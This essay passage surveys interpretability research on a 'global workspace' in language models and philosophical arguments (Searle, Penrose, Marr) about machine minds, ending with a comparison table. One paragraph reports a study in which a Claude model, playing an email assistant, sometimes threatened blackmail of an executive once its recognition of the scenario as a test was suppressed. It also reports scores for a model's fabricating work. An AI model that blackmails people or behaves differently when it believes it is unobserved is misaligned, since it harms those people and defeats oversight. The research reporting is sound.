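The best evidence for that reply is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which tests Anthropic's models against global workspace theory, an account of how people become aware of information. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared channel, the workspace, which all these processes can read.

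A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, *h*. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to *h* at layer *k* affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

*J*<sub>*k*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Multiplying *h* by *J*<sub>*k*</sub> and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of the words that this internal state tends to make the model produce. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to mention a concept from its use of that concept in a particular sentence.

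The researchers then altered the patterns they had found. They prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so different parts of the network were using the same pattern. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

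These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the strongest ones throughout, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Nobody designed this arrangement, which was already present after the model had learned to predict text and before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant.

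Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark but list important differences between the model and the brain. Signals in a brain circulate through the same circuits for as long as a thought lasts, whereas in a language model they pass through the layers once per token, so the model can think for longer only by writing more tokens. A brain's workspace "ignites", switching suddenly to one content, and so far there is only partial evidence of this in the model. The model also forms no lasting memories of its own.

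The finding supports the view that systems that reason flexibly tend to have a shared workspace, however they are built. It offers some support to Newell and Simon too, because the "France" pattern works rather like a symbol. But their hypothesis also requires symbols to combine into expressions. The method can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues also haven't tested how the workspace changes with a model's size, so they can't say whether more computing power would improve it.

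A model can have a brain-like workspace without having human motives. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant with an opportunity to blackmail an executive. It normally never did so, but it sometimes threatened blackmail when the researchers suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had identified the scenario as a test. Training can also change what the workspace contains. The researchers trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. On a test of whether it admitted fabricating work, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and removing the added ethical concepts raised the score to 0.22.

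Most of these results come from one company's research on its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of them on an open model. They also concern access consciousness, which means only that a system can report information, reason with it and act on it, so they do not show that Claude feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of feeling to disappear once scientists understand access in enough detail, but many philosophers think it would remain.

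### Whether computation is enough

Some philosophers deny that running a program could be enough to create a mind. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to write answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle argued that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

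The room gives the same answers whether or not Searle is right, so his argument has no bearing on what an hour of its work costs, how fast it replies or how many rooms an owner could run. The argument does matter for what people owe the machine, because if Searle is right, deleting a million copies of an AGI harms none of them.

Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematical understanding can't consist of running an algorithm. Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, but in his view mathematicians can see that such statements are true. He looked for the source of this ability in undiscovered physics in the brain. If he is right, a brain emulation on ordinary chips would lack something that people have, and more computing power would not provide it.

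The usual objection to Penrose's argument is that mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, but they make mistakes like everyone else. OpenAI's manuscripts don't refute Penrose, because a program might prove any number of theorems and still fail to prove the ones he has in mind. But they leave his limit with little economic importance, because hardly any job requires seeing the truth of a statement that no formal system could prove.

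### Where the accounts conflict

Marr's three levels help to distinguish accounts that conflict from accounts that address different subjects. For example, Newell and Simon made a claim about procedure and added that the system must be large enough. Moravec estimated how large the machinery has to be, so both accounts can be right.

Researchers and philosophers disagree about which problem a mind solves. Developers of language models bet that a system which predicts text well enough will learn most of what it needs to think. Dreyfus, LeCun, Silver and Sutton say the problem is how to act in the world. So far the developers' approach has worked better in mathematics and programming than in housework, where their critics' doubts have held up better.

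Marcus wants people to build symbolic reasoning into AI, while Sutton and LeCun want the system to learn its own methods. LeCun has called the hybrid approach, which combines symbolic reasoning with neural networks, "incompatible" with how those networks learn. Penrose disagrees with everyone who expects ordinary chips to be enough for general intelligence, but Searle disputes only whether the resulting system would understand anything.

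The table shows what each account, if correct, implies for an AGI. A dash means the account has no clear bearing on that property.

| Account | Marr's level | Price | Speed | Copies | Ownership | Suddenness | Way of learning | Likeness to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Machinery | Falls with the price of chips | Limited by chips and memory | As many as the chips allow | Data-centre owners first | Fairly gradual | General methods, at large scale | – |
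| Brain emulation | Machinery | Very high at first | A few times human at most on today's chips | Few at first | Whoever holds the scan and the chips | Sudden if chips are already cheap | As a person learns | Very close if the copy is accurate |
| Algorithmic insight | Procedure | Possibly very low | Possibly far above human | Possibly very many | The discoverer, until the idea leaks | Possibly very sudden | Depends on the insight | Probably low |
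| Data and stored knowledge | Procedure | Includes the cost of expert examples | – | – | Holders of scarce data have an advantage | One occupation at a time | From human examples | Human beliefs, uneven skills |
| Symbolic and hybrid | Procedure | Lower where rules are known | – | – | – | – | From fewer examples, plus explicit rules | Fewer slips in logic |
| Embodied | Problem | Includes a robot | Limited by physical action | Limited by robot production | Robot owners | Gradual | By acting in the world | Close only with a similar body and needs |
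| World models and experience | Problem and procedure | Higher if each copy learns separately | Fast in simulation, slow in real trials | Fewer if each copy learns separately | Owners of good practice environments have an advantage | Slower where trials take time | From observation and results, throughout working life | Less human as experience grows |
| Brain-inspired | Procedure | Possibly low | – | Many if it needs few chips | Widespread if it needs few chips | Possibly sudden | Efficiently, as people do | Similar abilities, uncertain motives |
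| Searle | Machinery | – | – | – | – | – | – | Same conduct, no understanding |
| Penrose | Machinery | – | – | – | – | – | – | Lacks some mathematical insight |
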